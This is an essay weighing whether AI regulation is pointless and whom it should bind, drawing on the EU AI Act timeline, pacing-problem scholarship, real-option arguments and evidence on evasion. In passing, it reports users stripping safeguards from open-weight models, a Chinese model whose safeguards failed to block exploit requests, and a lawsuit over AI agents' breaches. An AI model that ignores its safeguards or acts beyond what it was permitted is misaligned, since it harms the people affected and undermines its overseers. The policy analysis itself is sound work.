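# Is AI Regulation Pointless, and Should It Target Engineers, Companies or Systems?

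## What does it mean to regulate AI, and whom can a rule bind?

AI regulation means the legal rules that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and laws on the developers of the most capable models took effect in California and New York in 2026. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They complain that the media use "AI legislation" for bills on deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue AI systems alike.

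Arguments about AI regulation involve two disputes. The first is whether regulation achieves anything. The second assumes that it can, and is about whether to target the engineers who build AI, the companies that employ them, the training runs that produce models, or the ways customers use them. People easily confuse the two disputes, because a good objection to one kind of rule can sound like an objection to all of them. Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science, is a sceptic, but he keeps them separate in *Regulating AI Development*. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine, and already do. His doubts are about attempts to restrain the development of more capable systems, where the knowledge is public and the chips are for sale. Whether regulation is pointless may therefore depend on the stage of a model's life at which it applies.

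### One model, from chip to user

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and laws often define it by the computation used to train it. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that people also use the term for any model above a fixed level of risk. The choice of meaning matters to legislators because a model leaves the first category as better ones appear, while the second category keeps growing and comes to include models far behind the state of the art.

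The AI supply chain starts with chips. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and one company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use. These firms decide whom to sell to, and governments can bind them with export controls. Most developers then rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A cloud provider already meters what each customer uses and can cut a customer off at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews work by researchers who, for this reason, want cloud providers to check customers' identities, keep records and help enforce the rules. But control at this level is blunt. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a limit on chips holds back climate modelling as much as weapons development.

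Data suppliers and the developer's staff decide what the model learns from, and rules can bind both. Illinois requires companies to obtain consent before they collect biometric data, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete whole models after egregious misuse of data.

The training run comes next. It produces the model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) on that data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second phase, developers alternate between refining the model and testing it until the results satisfy them. Engineers prepare the data, set up the run and carry out the tests. Managers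 approve the budget, set the schedule and decide which test results are good enough, and the company owns the outcome.

Existing law mostly binds companies. Curl and Rozenshtein list seven kinds of actor in the field, from chip makers to end users, and neither engineers nor managers are among them. The EU AI Act is similar. Its definition of a "provider", quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), covers any natural or legal person who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A lone programmer who sells an app can therefore be a provider, but an employee of a large developer ordinarily is not, because the product carries the employer's name. To bind that employee, a legislator has to write a rule for individuals, such as a professional licence or personal liability for executives.

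During or after testing, the company can deploy the model internally, for instance on its own code and research, before any customer has seen it. Management decides on internal deployment, and the developer is the natural party to bind because there is no customer yet. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about this stage. A duty that begins at public release comes too late to cover it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants a pause at this stage of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one.

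Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by selling access, building it into a product or releasing its weights (its parameters). How a model is deployed determines whom a rule can still bind afterwards. The developer of a closed-weight model controls the interface through which customers send requests, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A rule about an open-weight model therefore has to bind the developer before release, or whoever hosts and runs the copies.

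Another business often stands between the developer and the user, such as a bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model. If the bank buys the chatbot ready-made and uses it under its own authority, the bank is a "deployer" under the EU act. If it builds the chatbot itself on that model and puts it into service under its own name, it is the chatbot's "provider". In both cases the bank decides what task the model performs and whether a person checks the results, so such businesses are the obvious target for rules on lending or medical diagnosis. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that, under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it later substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. The user at the end of the chain decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. Much of what a user can do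 wrong with AI, such as hacking or defamation, is already unlawful whatever tool is used.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells applications built on them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that when the roles are split among several companies, none of them has a complete picture of how the system works. Responsibility can then fall on the weakest party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that software providers have sometimes made end users responsible for managing risks when those users had little practical control over those risks. Some safeguards also work better upstream. For example, a developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than its many customers can by each adding their own filter.

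Accident law's principle for such cases is to hold liable the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a chatbot that offers plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked with a doctor. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest, so the principle doesn't settle who should be liable.

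### What the law can demand

Legislators have seven main tools. Most of them can attach to more than one of the actors above.

| Tool | How it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A company publishes information, or gives it to a regulator: test results, safety plans, reports of accidents. | Before harm, except for accident reports |
| Registration | A developer enters a model or computing facility in an official list. Entry implies no judgement of its safety. | Before harm |
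| Licence | A person or company needs permission to carry on an activity, and a regulator can take the permission away. | Before harm |
| Product approval | A regulator examines a particular design or product and permits its sale or use. | Before harm |
| Audit | An independent assessor checks whether a company does what the law, or its own safety plan, requires. | Usually before harm, and repeatedly |
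| Liability for damages | A court orders the responsible party to compensate the victim. | After harm, though fear of a lawsuit works earlier |
| Criminal penalty | A court fines or imprisons someone for a forbidden act. | After the act, which may come before any harm |

Real laws combine them. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is mainly a disclosure law, but the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million if a developer fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own published safety framework. Toner and Fist favoured a register of large models as a first step for the United States, like the one companies must join to do business in a state. Developers would report the computation they used, the results of tests for dangerous abilities and their security practices, and the agency running the register would build up expertise over time. Licences are more demanding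 and more varied, since one could cover a company, an engineer or any training run above a compute threshold (a set number of computing operations).

Criminal law usually applies to users. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. But criminal law can also apply to developers. A bill in Tennessee proposed making it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support.

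### Before harm or after it

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, and Amodei disagree more about when the law should constrain AI companies than about whether it should. Amodei would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases in advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks believes product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that he objects to an approval process that would override liability.

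Europe has strengthened liability too, alongside its AI Act. According to DataGuidance, its new Product Liability Directive treats the developer of AI software as a manufacturer and imposes strict liability, so a victim has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not carelessness. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, California's lawsuit against OpenAI over breaches by the company's AI agents is an early test of the same approach. The difficulty, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is that the state is acting after the event and applying laws written for human conduct to the conduct of software.

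Rules that apply before harm occurs are most useful when the harm would be fast or irreversible, as when a forged video swings an election in its last days. But someone has to predict the harm to write such rules, and because AI has so many uses, they tend to restrict harmless activity too. Rules that apply after harm occurs are based on real cases and can be narrower, but victims bear the loss first and must find the money to sue. Losses too small to justify a lawsuit may go uncompensated even when they add up to a large sum, and the defendant may be unable to pay after a great disaster.

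Laws that apply after harm occurs can deter harm as well as compensate for it, but deterrence depends on detection. Curl and Rozenshtein cite criminology research that found the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They infer that, for AI, spending on monitoring may deter more than raising fines.

### When is a rule pointless?

A rule is pointless, in a sense that evidence can settle, if behaviour and harm would be much the same without it. Behaviour here means the conduct the rule targets, such as whether a company tests a model for dangerous abilities and holds it back when the tests go badly, and excludes extra paperwork. People also call a law pointless when they mean that it came late, that clever firms dodge it or that it costs too much.

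On this test, a law can fail even if everyone obeys it. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their frontier models in 2025, and that most such efforts were voluntary. A law requiring those companies to publish frameworks would have no effect unless it improved what they do or stopped one of them from quietly dropping the practice later. A law can also pass the test while many people break it. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people split large payments to stay below that threshold. These people evade the rule, but whether it is pointless depends on how much crime it still catches or deters.

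Nobody can observe what would have happened without a law, so evidence of its effect has to come from comparisons, such as between companies it covers and companies it doesn't, or between the same companies before and after it. Its effect on harm is especially hard to measure because the worst outcomes that legislators fear from frontier models are rare, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the law prevented one.

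AI regulation can be imperfect without being pointless. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that early steam train regulators worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. They recommend revising rules over time, since governments can correct a first rule that addressed the wrong danger, and deciding to wait for certainty also has consequences. They concede that institutions tend to keep old rules even when new evidence counts against them.

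A more serious objection is that a rule can do harm. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight or burdens the honest while others ignore it. Koonin thinks the same of treaties to restrain AI development worldwide, which he thinks would bind democracies but not their rivals. But he denies that the difficulty of checking compliance makes domestic oversight "pointless", because such oversight can still make companies within a country's borders more open and accountable.

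The claim that regulating AI is futile contains three separate claims. The first is that law is too slow, which scholars call the pacing problem. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Rusbridger supports it with a history of embarrassing hearings, including one in 2018 where a US senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money from a free product. But his examples show lawmakers' ignorance, which specialist staff could fix more easily than they could fix delay.

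The second claim is that companies and users evade the rules. Koonin argues that a developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its operations or release its models openly. He adds that a training run on rented computers can look like weather forecasting from the outside. The Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026) argues that there is no hope of global regulation, because technology companies act globally and states do not.

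Third, critics say that rules serve the companies they bind. When the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on the same day in November 2026, Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls it foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but is just as unwilling to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The critics' claim does not fit the test well, because a rule that shuts out competitors does change behaviour. Capture would make regulation futile only if the public were no safer as a result.

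The three claims need to be examined separately because answering one does not answer the others. Making legislators better informed would not solve the problem of developers moving abroad, and even if no developer can escape a rule, the largest developers may still have written it.

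## Is lawmaking too slow for AI?

The writer Larry Downes stated the pacing problem as a general law in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the problem in 2011 in fields such as robotics and biotechnology, and applied it to AI in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation who quotes Downes on the blog Technology Liberation Front, names three causes: inventors keep combining existing technologies into new ones, the public adopts new tools quickly and expects better ones, and governments have become worse at adapting. The public has adopted AI quickly. Tekla Emborg notes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) that ChatGPT reached 100 million users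 in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years.

David Collingridge described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Few people depend on a new technology, so changing or banning it disrupts little, but its harms show only once many people use it. By then, businesses have built products on it and customers have organised their lives around it, so correcting the harms disrupts everyone who depends on it.

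Thierer treats the Collingridge dilemma as the pacing problem restated, but the two call for different remedies. Even a parliament that could pass laws overnight, and so had no pacing problem, would face the Collingridge dilemma, because it would not know which law to pass. Better information early on would help, as would a way to keep the technology easy to change later. Many scholars instead favour the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that an innovation is safe before they introduce it. Thierer complains that its advocates seldom say what this would require in practice.

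### The argument in 2026

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is worse because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, so more testing would provide only some of the missing evidence. Companies also withhold much of what they know, including what data they trained on and what safety problems came up.

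According to the same report, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The report illustrates this pacing problem with the compute threshold. Developers have found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that computation.

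Rusbridger's most telling example of legislators' ignorance is the financial crisis of 2008, when few British MPs understood the derivatives that had brought down the banks. Regulators and the banks' own boards did not understand them either, because almost all the expertise was inside the trading firms. If AI is similar, a regulator will help only if it can hire people who understand the technology. Rusbridger's count of expert MPs is weaker evidence. He asked ChatGPT, which named only one of the 650 members as having a relevant background, Allison Gardner, who has a doctorate in computational biology. Few MPs are pharmacologists or aircraft engineers either, but parliaments regulate drugs and aircraft through agencies that employ such people. Britain has begun to do this for AI with its AI Security Institute, which supplied the secretariat for Bengio's report.

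The most radical version is Heidelberg's *Nobody's Decision* (2026), which argues that AI grew out of the same ambition as modern bureaucracy. Early researchers such as Herbert Simon studied organisations as well as computers, and they worked at a time when administering society had outgrown human abilities. He concludes that regulators cannot control AI from the outside. They will need AI to do it, and each attempt will make them more dependent on AI. Heidelberg calls the problem "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment.

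Heidelberg is probably right that regulators will need AI, since no human staff could read everything that millions of AI agents do. But needing a powerful tool to enforce a rule does not make the rule futile. Tax inspectors use computers to audit companies that keep their accounts on computers. The danger is that the AI used for oversight could fail in the same way as the system it watches. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models can process information alike and so share weaknesses. A regulator that relied on a model made by one of the companies it supervised would be especially exposed. This is a good reason for regulators to keep other sources of evidence, such as inspections and whistleblowers, but it does not support Heidelberg's conclusion that "we cannot regulate AI".

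### The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

Both sides cite the EU AI Act more than any other case. The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and imposed few on the rest. It had no category for a model that could do all of these things. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Council and the Parliament were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. Emborg recounts that in the last weeks of negotiation, in December 2023, negotiators still disagreed about whether to cover frontier models. The EU published the act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

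The EU AI Act's duties take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, and from the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
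| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

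The law is therefore partly in force. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August. Isalia Stieffatre of Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that developers have until 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were already on the market when the duties began.

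The two postponements in the table come from an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies were counting on technical standards to comply with the high-risk duties, because under the act, a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The law firm Cooley writes that industry and member states raised serious concerns, since without standards it was unclear how a company could prove that it complied.

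The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Members of the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates that vote to 16 June 2026 and the Council's adoption to 29 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. The first of the missing standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of compliance as a standard.

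Several generations of models came out during this time. When the Commission made its proposal, OpenAI's leading language model was GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before the EU published the act, and GPT-5 five days after the duties on general-purpose models began. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching those duties until a year after they began, 44 months after the launch of ChatGPT. The last high-risk duties will apply more than seven years after the proposal. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. The standards bodies missed both their deadlines in the same year.

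These figures support the pacing problem and show where the delay arose. The EU took 39 months to get from proposal to publication, and the last duties will apply 49 months after that, so more than half of the time comes after the vote. The immediate cause of the postponement was a shortage of technical detail. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators split it off from a larger package and fast-tracked it to beat the August deadline. The EU can evidently make law faster than it did between 2021 and 2024, at least when the aim is to relieve companies of a burden.

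EU lawmakers may not have used the extra time well. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU only gave itself more time. White & Case likewise advises clients that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". If the remaining standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice at the end of 2027.

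Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks the fault lies in the act's design. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, responds to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who had called for a pause. The act's broad definition of AI is supposed to make it future-proof, but Schrepel argues that breadth does not make a law resilient. Legislators assumed that risk depends on the sector where people use a system, then had to add a second set of rules, based on what a model can do, because general-purpose models cut across all sectors. He expects technology to break the new structure too, and he thinks the act provides no good way to notice when this happens, since nobody continuously monitors its effects. The Commission can amend technical details through delegated acts, which avoid the full legislative procedure, but he considers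 that process slow and often politicised.

Schrepel wants the law to include sensors and triggers. Companies would report data in machine-readable form, and a set number of incidents, or a set cost of compliance for small firms, would start a revision. The idea suits a field where nobody can forecast the next change. It would need careful design, though, because reported incidents rise when more people use AI or when reporting improves, even if each use is becoming safer. His charge that the act risks freezing innovation in yesterday's framework seems too strong after the Omnibus, which added a ban on "nudifier" apps. The ban was set to apply from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The framework can change, but so far the large changes have needed a hurried political effort.

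### What European experts expect

Experts on European AI policy mostly agree that governments will fall behind. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, in which experts answer several rounds of questions without knowing who else is taking part. The method is designed to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them, whereas an ordinary Delphi study pushes the group towards consensus. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, for a total of 29 different people.

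In the first round, the 22 respondents rated how likely it was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps. On a five-point scale, 45 per cent called this likely and 36 per cent very likely, a total of 18 people. The other four chose the middle of the scale.

This is informed opinion, and the evidence for it is thin. About six in seven of those invited did not reply, only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry, and the answers predate the delays to the AI Act. Still, the panel did not consider regulation hopeless. In the second round, 80 per cent disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. Asked what would keep the act up to date, the panel gave the highest rating to enough resources for the authorities that enforce it, which 84 per cent considered important. This ranked above the act's risk-based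 approach and its technology-neutral definition of AI. One respondent wrote that the claim that regulation lags behind innovation is old and not universally true, and that the purpose of regulation is to set out values that new technologies must meet.

### Does slow mean pointless?

A law that arrives three years late fails to prevent three years of harm, but it is pointless only if the harm is already irreversible or the technology has changed so much that the law no longer applies to anything important. Changes in technology won't make the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems irrelevant. Employers, for example, used software to screen job applicants in 2021 and still do, and a rule about such screening works much the same for each generation of model. A rule about how developers build models is more likely to go out of date.

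Existing law also applies to AI before legislatures pass new statutes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and defamation covers AI without amendment, because it deals with what people do to one another, whatever tools they use. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone, and warns that hasty statutes can lock in early designs and protect large firms. He cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, stopped operating in the state. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, reports more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. Officials with existing powers can also move quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, when it used export controls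 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

General law also has gaps. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Authorities then have to enforce the law. Experts in the Delphi study complained that European authorities had done little about ChatGPT, which in their view breaches existing privacy and copyright law. Enforcing those laws required no new statute, so slow lawmaking cannot explain the inaction.

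Legislators can also write laws that age more slowly, for example by enacting a broad standard and letting an agency fill in the details. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, unlike a speed limit, and it still made sense when cars became faster. The EU tried something like this with its high-risk duties, and then had to wait for the details. Delegation helps only if the body filling in the details is faster than the legislature. Dickinson doubts that American agencies are. He says courts and legislatures have added so many procedures for making regulations that agencies avoid making them, a process scholars call ossification. Agencies then issue informal guidance, which is faster but less accountable. Emborg sees a similar loss of accountability in Europe, since wide powers for the Commission mean fewer decisions by elected legislators, though the Parliament and the Council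 can each block a delegated act.

Numbers are the easiest part of a law to update. For instance, the European Commission can change the EU's training-compute threshold for the largest models by delegated act. But if developers now get much of their improvement from computation after training, changing that threshold will not help much, and the regulator needs the power to change what it measures.

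Marchant's answer to the pacing problem is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce. These are quicker to write, are easier to abandon when they fail, and can apply across borders. In his best example, leading journals publish only stem cell research that follows agreed standards, so scientists comply. Insurers can apply similar pressure by refusing to cover companies that ignore a guideline, and courts may come to treat an established guideline as the measure of reasonable care. Marchant also warns against waiting for statutes, noting that fifteen years after people began telling him that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, the United States still had no law specific to it.

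However, when Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez assessed 634 soft-law programmes on AI against more than 100 criteria, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme would do what it promised. Marchant accepts that voluntary guidelines work best when companies gain by following them, and that AI often requires companies to act against their own interests, such as by giving up profitable ways to manipulate users. One Delphi respondent said that AI developers in Britain had promised the government early access to models for testing and then not provided it. Soft law can help until a statute is passed, but where safety conflicts with profit it needs a journal, an insurer or a regulator to enforce it.

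### The case for waiting

Rinehart accepts that law is slower than AI but argues that this is often an advantage. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. When a company can invest now or later, the ability to wait is valuable because the company may learn more before it commits. A government that has not yet regulated has a similar option, which it uses up by passing a rule.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule would cost $80 million, including $10 million in the first year. There is an even chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the rule would prevent $200 million of damage, including $20 million in the first year. Otherwise it would prevent nothing. After a year, everyone will know whether the technology is harmful.

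| Choice | Net benefit if harmful | Net benefit if harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | $120 million | −$80 million | $20 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $110 million | $0 | $55 million |
| Pass a rule now that expires after a year unless renewed | $120 million | −$10 million | $55 million |

The permanent rule is worth having because its average benefit is positive. But waiting is worth $35 million more, a difference called the option value of delay, because the government avoids paying for a rule it turns out not to need.

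The result depends on the assumptions. If half of the $200 million in damage comes in the first year, the average value of waiting falls to $15 million, which is less than the value of acting at once. It also falls to $15 million if the later cost of the rule rises from $70 million to $150 million because businesses have come to depend on the technology, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. If the government learns nothing new during the year, it gains nothing by waiting, because it faces the same gamble as before, and people may be harmed in the meantime.

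For AI, all three assumptions are open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence about new risks is often slow to emerge, and that companies hold much of it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which suggests that a technology can become entrenched before a government has finished its first consultation. One remark in the Delphi study was that waiting for wide adoption may let the market settle into an unsafe state that is harder to change. Rinehart replies that existing law covers harms in the meantime, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". The first point is reasonable for ordinary harms such as fraud, but the second is hard to accept for an irreversible harm unless detection comes early enough to stop it. Early detection would probably require companies to report what they find in testing, so a disclosure law can be part of a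 strategy of waiting. Such a law commits the government to little and gives it more information while it waits.

The last row of the table shows why some scholars recommend expiry dates, or sunset clauses. A temporary rule protects people during the first year and still lets the government drop it if the fear proves groundless. In the example, it does as well as waiting, and much better if harm comes early. It also counters institutions' tendency to keep old rules out of habit. But a useful rule can lapse because legislators are busy or because its opponents need only block the renewal. Companies may also put off complying in the hope that the rule will lapse. The Omnibus may have encouraged this, since it gave firms that had delayed preparing for the high-risk duties at least another 12 months, when firms that prepared on time had already spent the money.

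## Would developers and users simply get around the rules?

Even a rule that arrives in time fails if the people it targets can easily avoid it. Users can download a model that no company controls, or reach a blocked service through a connection in another country. Developers can move their work abroad or buy smuggled chips, and governments that reject the rule can let their own companies carry on. Each of these routes takes some effort or expense, and each works against only some kinds of rule.

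### Downloading an open-weight model

Closed models come with safeguards, such as refusing to write malware. A user who wants to avoid them can download an open-weight model and remove any safeguards it has. The download is free, but the user must pay for computing power and accept a model that is some months behind the best.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were between two and six months behind when they came out, with no steady trend. Companies may have had equally good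 private models earlier, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

The lag is also longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months for October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

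These months matter because a model's abilities remain available once its weights are public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights came out in November, matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on the Chinese model's predecessor, Kimi K3, did not block requests to develop exploits.

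The largest open-weight models need data-centre chips, which a user can rent. Users who want to run a model at home, where no provider can monitor them, have to wait longer for frontier-level performance. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

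Open weights defeat rules that rely on a developer to monitor its customers or refuse their requests. They barely weaken rules on how businesses use AI, because a bank that assesses borrowers with a downloaded model still has to obey lending law. A government can forbid the release of weights only by developers within its reach. A US ban this autumn would have kept the weights of Amazon's Ergo off the internet, but those of Kimi, a stronger model, would still have been available.

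### Moving the work abroad

Koonin's warning that developers could leave a strict country is plausible for a small company. But a frontier developer needs a huge number of chips, and most of them are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. A developer that moved could rent American chips remotely, but American rules on cloud providers could still apply to it.

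A company can move to escape rules that depend on where it is based or where it trains its models, but not rules that depend on where it sells. The EU AI Act, for instance, applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever its offices are. Large developers want customers in rich countries, which gives those countries leverage over companies based elsewhere.

Italy tested that hold in 2023. On 1 April its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI, an American company, responded to the authority's concerns rather than give up its Italian users, and the authority lifted the ban before the end of the month. This is only one case. A company will leave a market if complying costs more than it earns there, so the EU has more leverage than Italy alone. Losing market access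 is a weaker threat to a developer that gives its model weights away, since it has less revenue to lose.

### Connecting through another country

Many Italian users got around the national block before OpenAI complied. The usual way to do this is with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's connection through a server in another country. A VPN takes minutes to set up and is free or costs a few euros a month.

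Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University, studied the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* by comparing Italy's Google searches with those of other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale of relative interest, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, also rose. The number of people entering Tor through bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, went up by about 9 per cent.

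The economists also looked at whether the ban disrupted work, using records for over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished piece of software fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. People still cite this result, but a larger study has replaced the first. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured output differently. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code. Less experienced programmers, identified by their newer accounts, briefly produced more without ChatGPT.

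The lack of an overall effect does not prove that everyone evaded the ban. ChatGPT may not have mattered much to programmers in early 2023, and GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, remained available. Searches for VPNs also don't measure how many people went on to use one. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, shows that these searches returned to normal after the ban ended, which suggests that people had wanted VPNs for ChatGPT, but it also lacked data on individual users.

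The ban shows that blocking a website does little to stop individuals who want to use it, but it is much weaker evidence about organisations. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines, and a hospital is unlikely to build its diagnostic system on a connection it has to hide. A VPN therefore lets individuals get around rules about what they may access, but has little effect on rules about what businesses may do.

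### Smuggling chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved many there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

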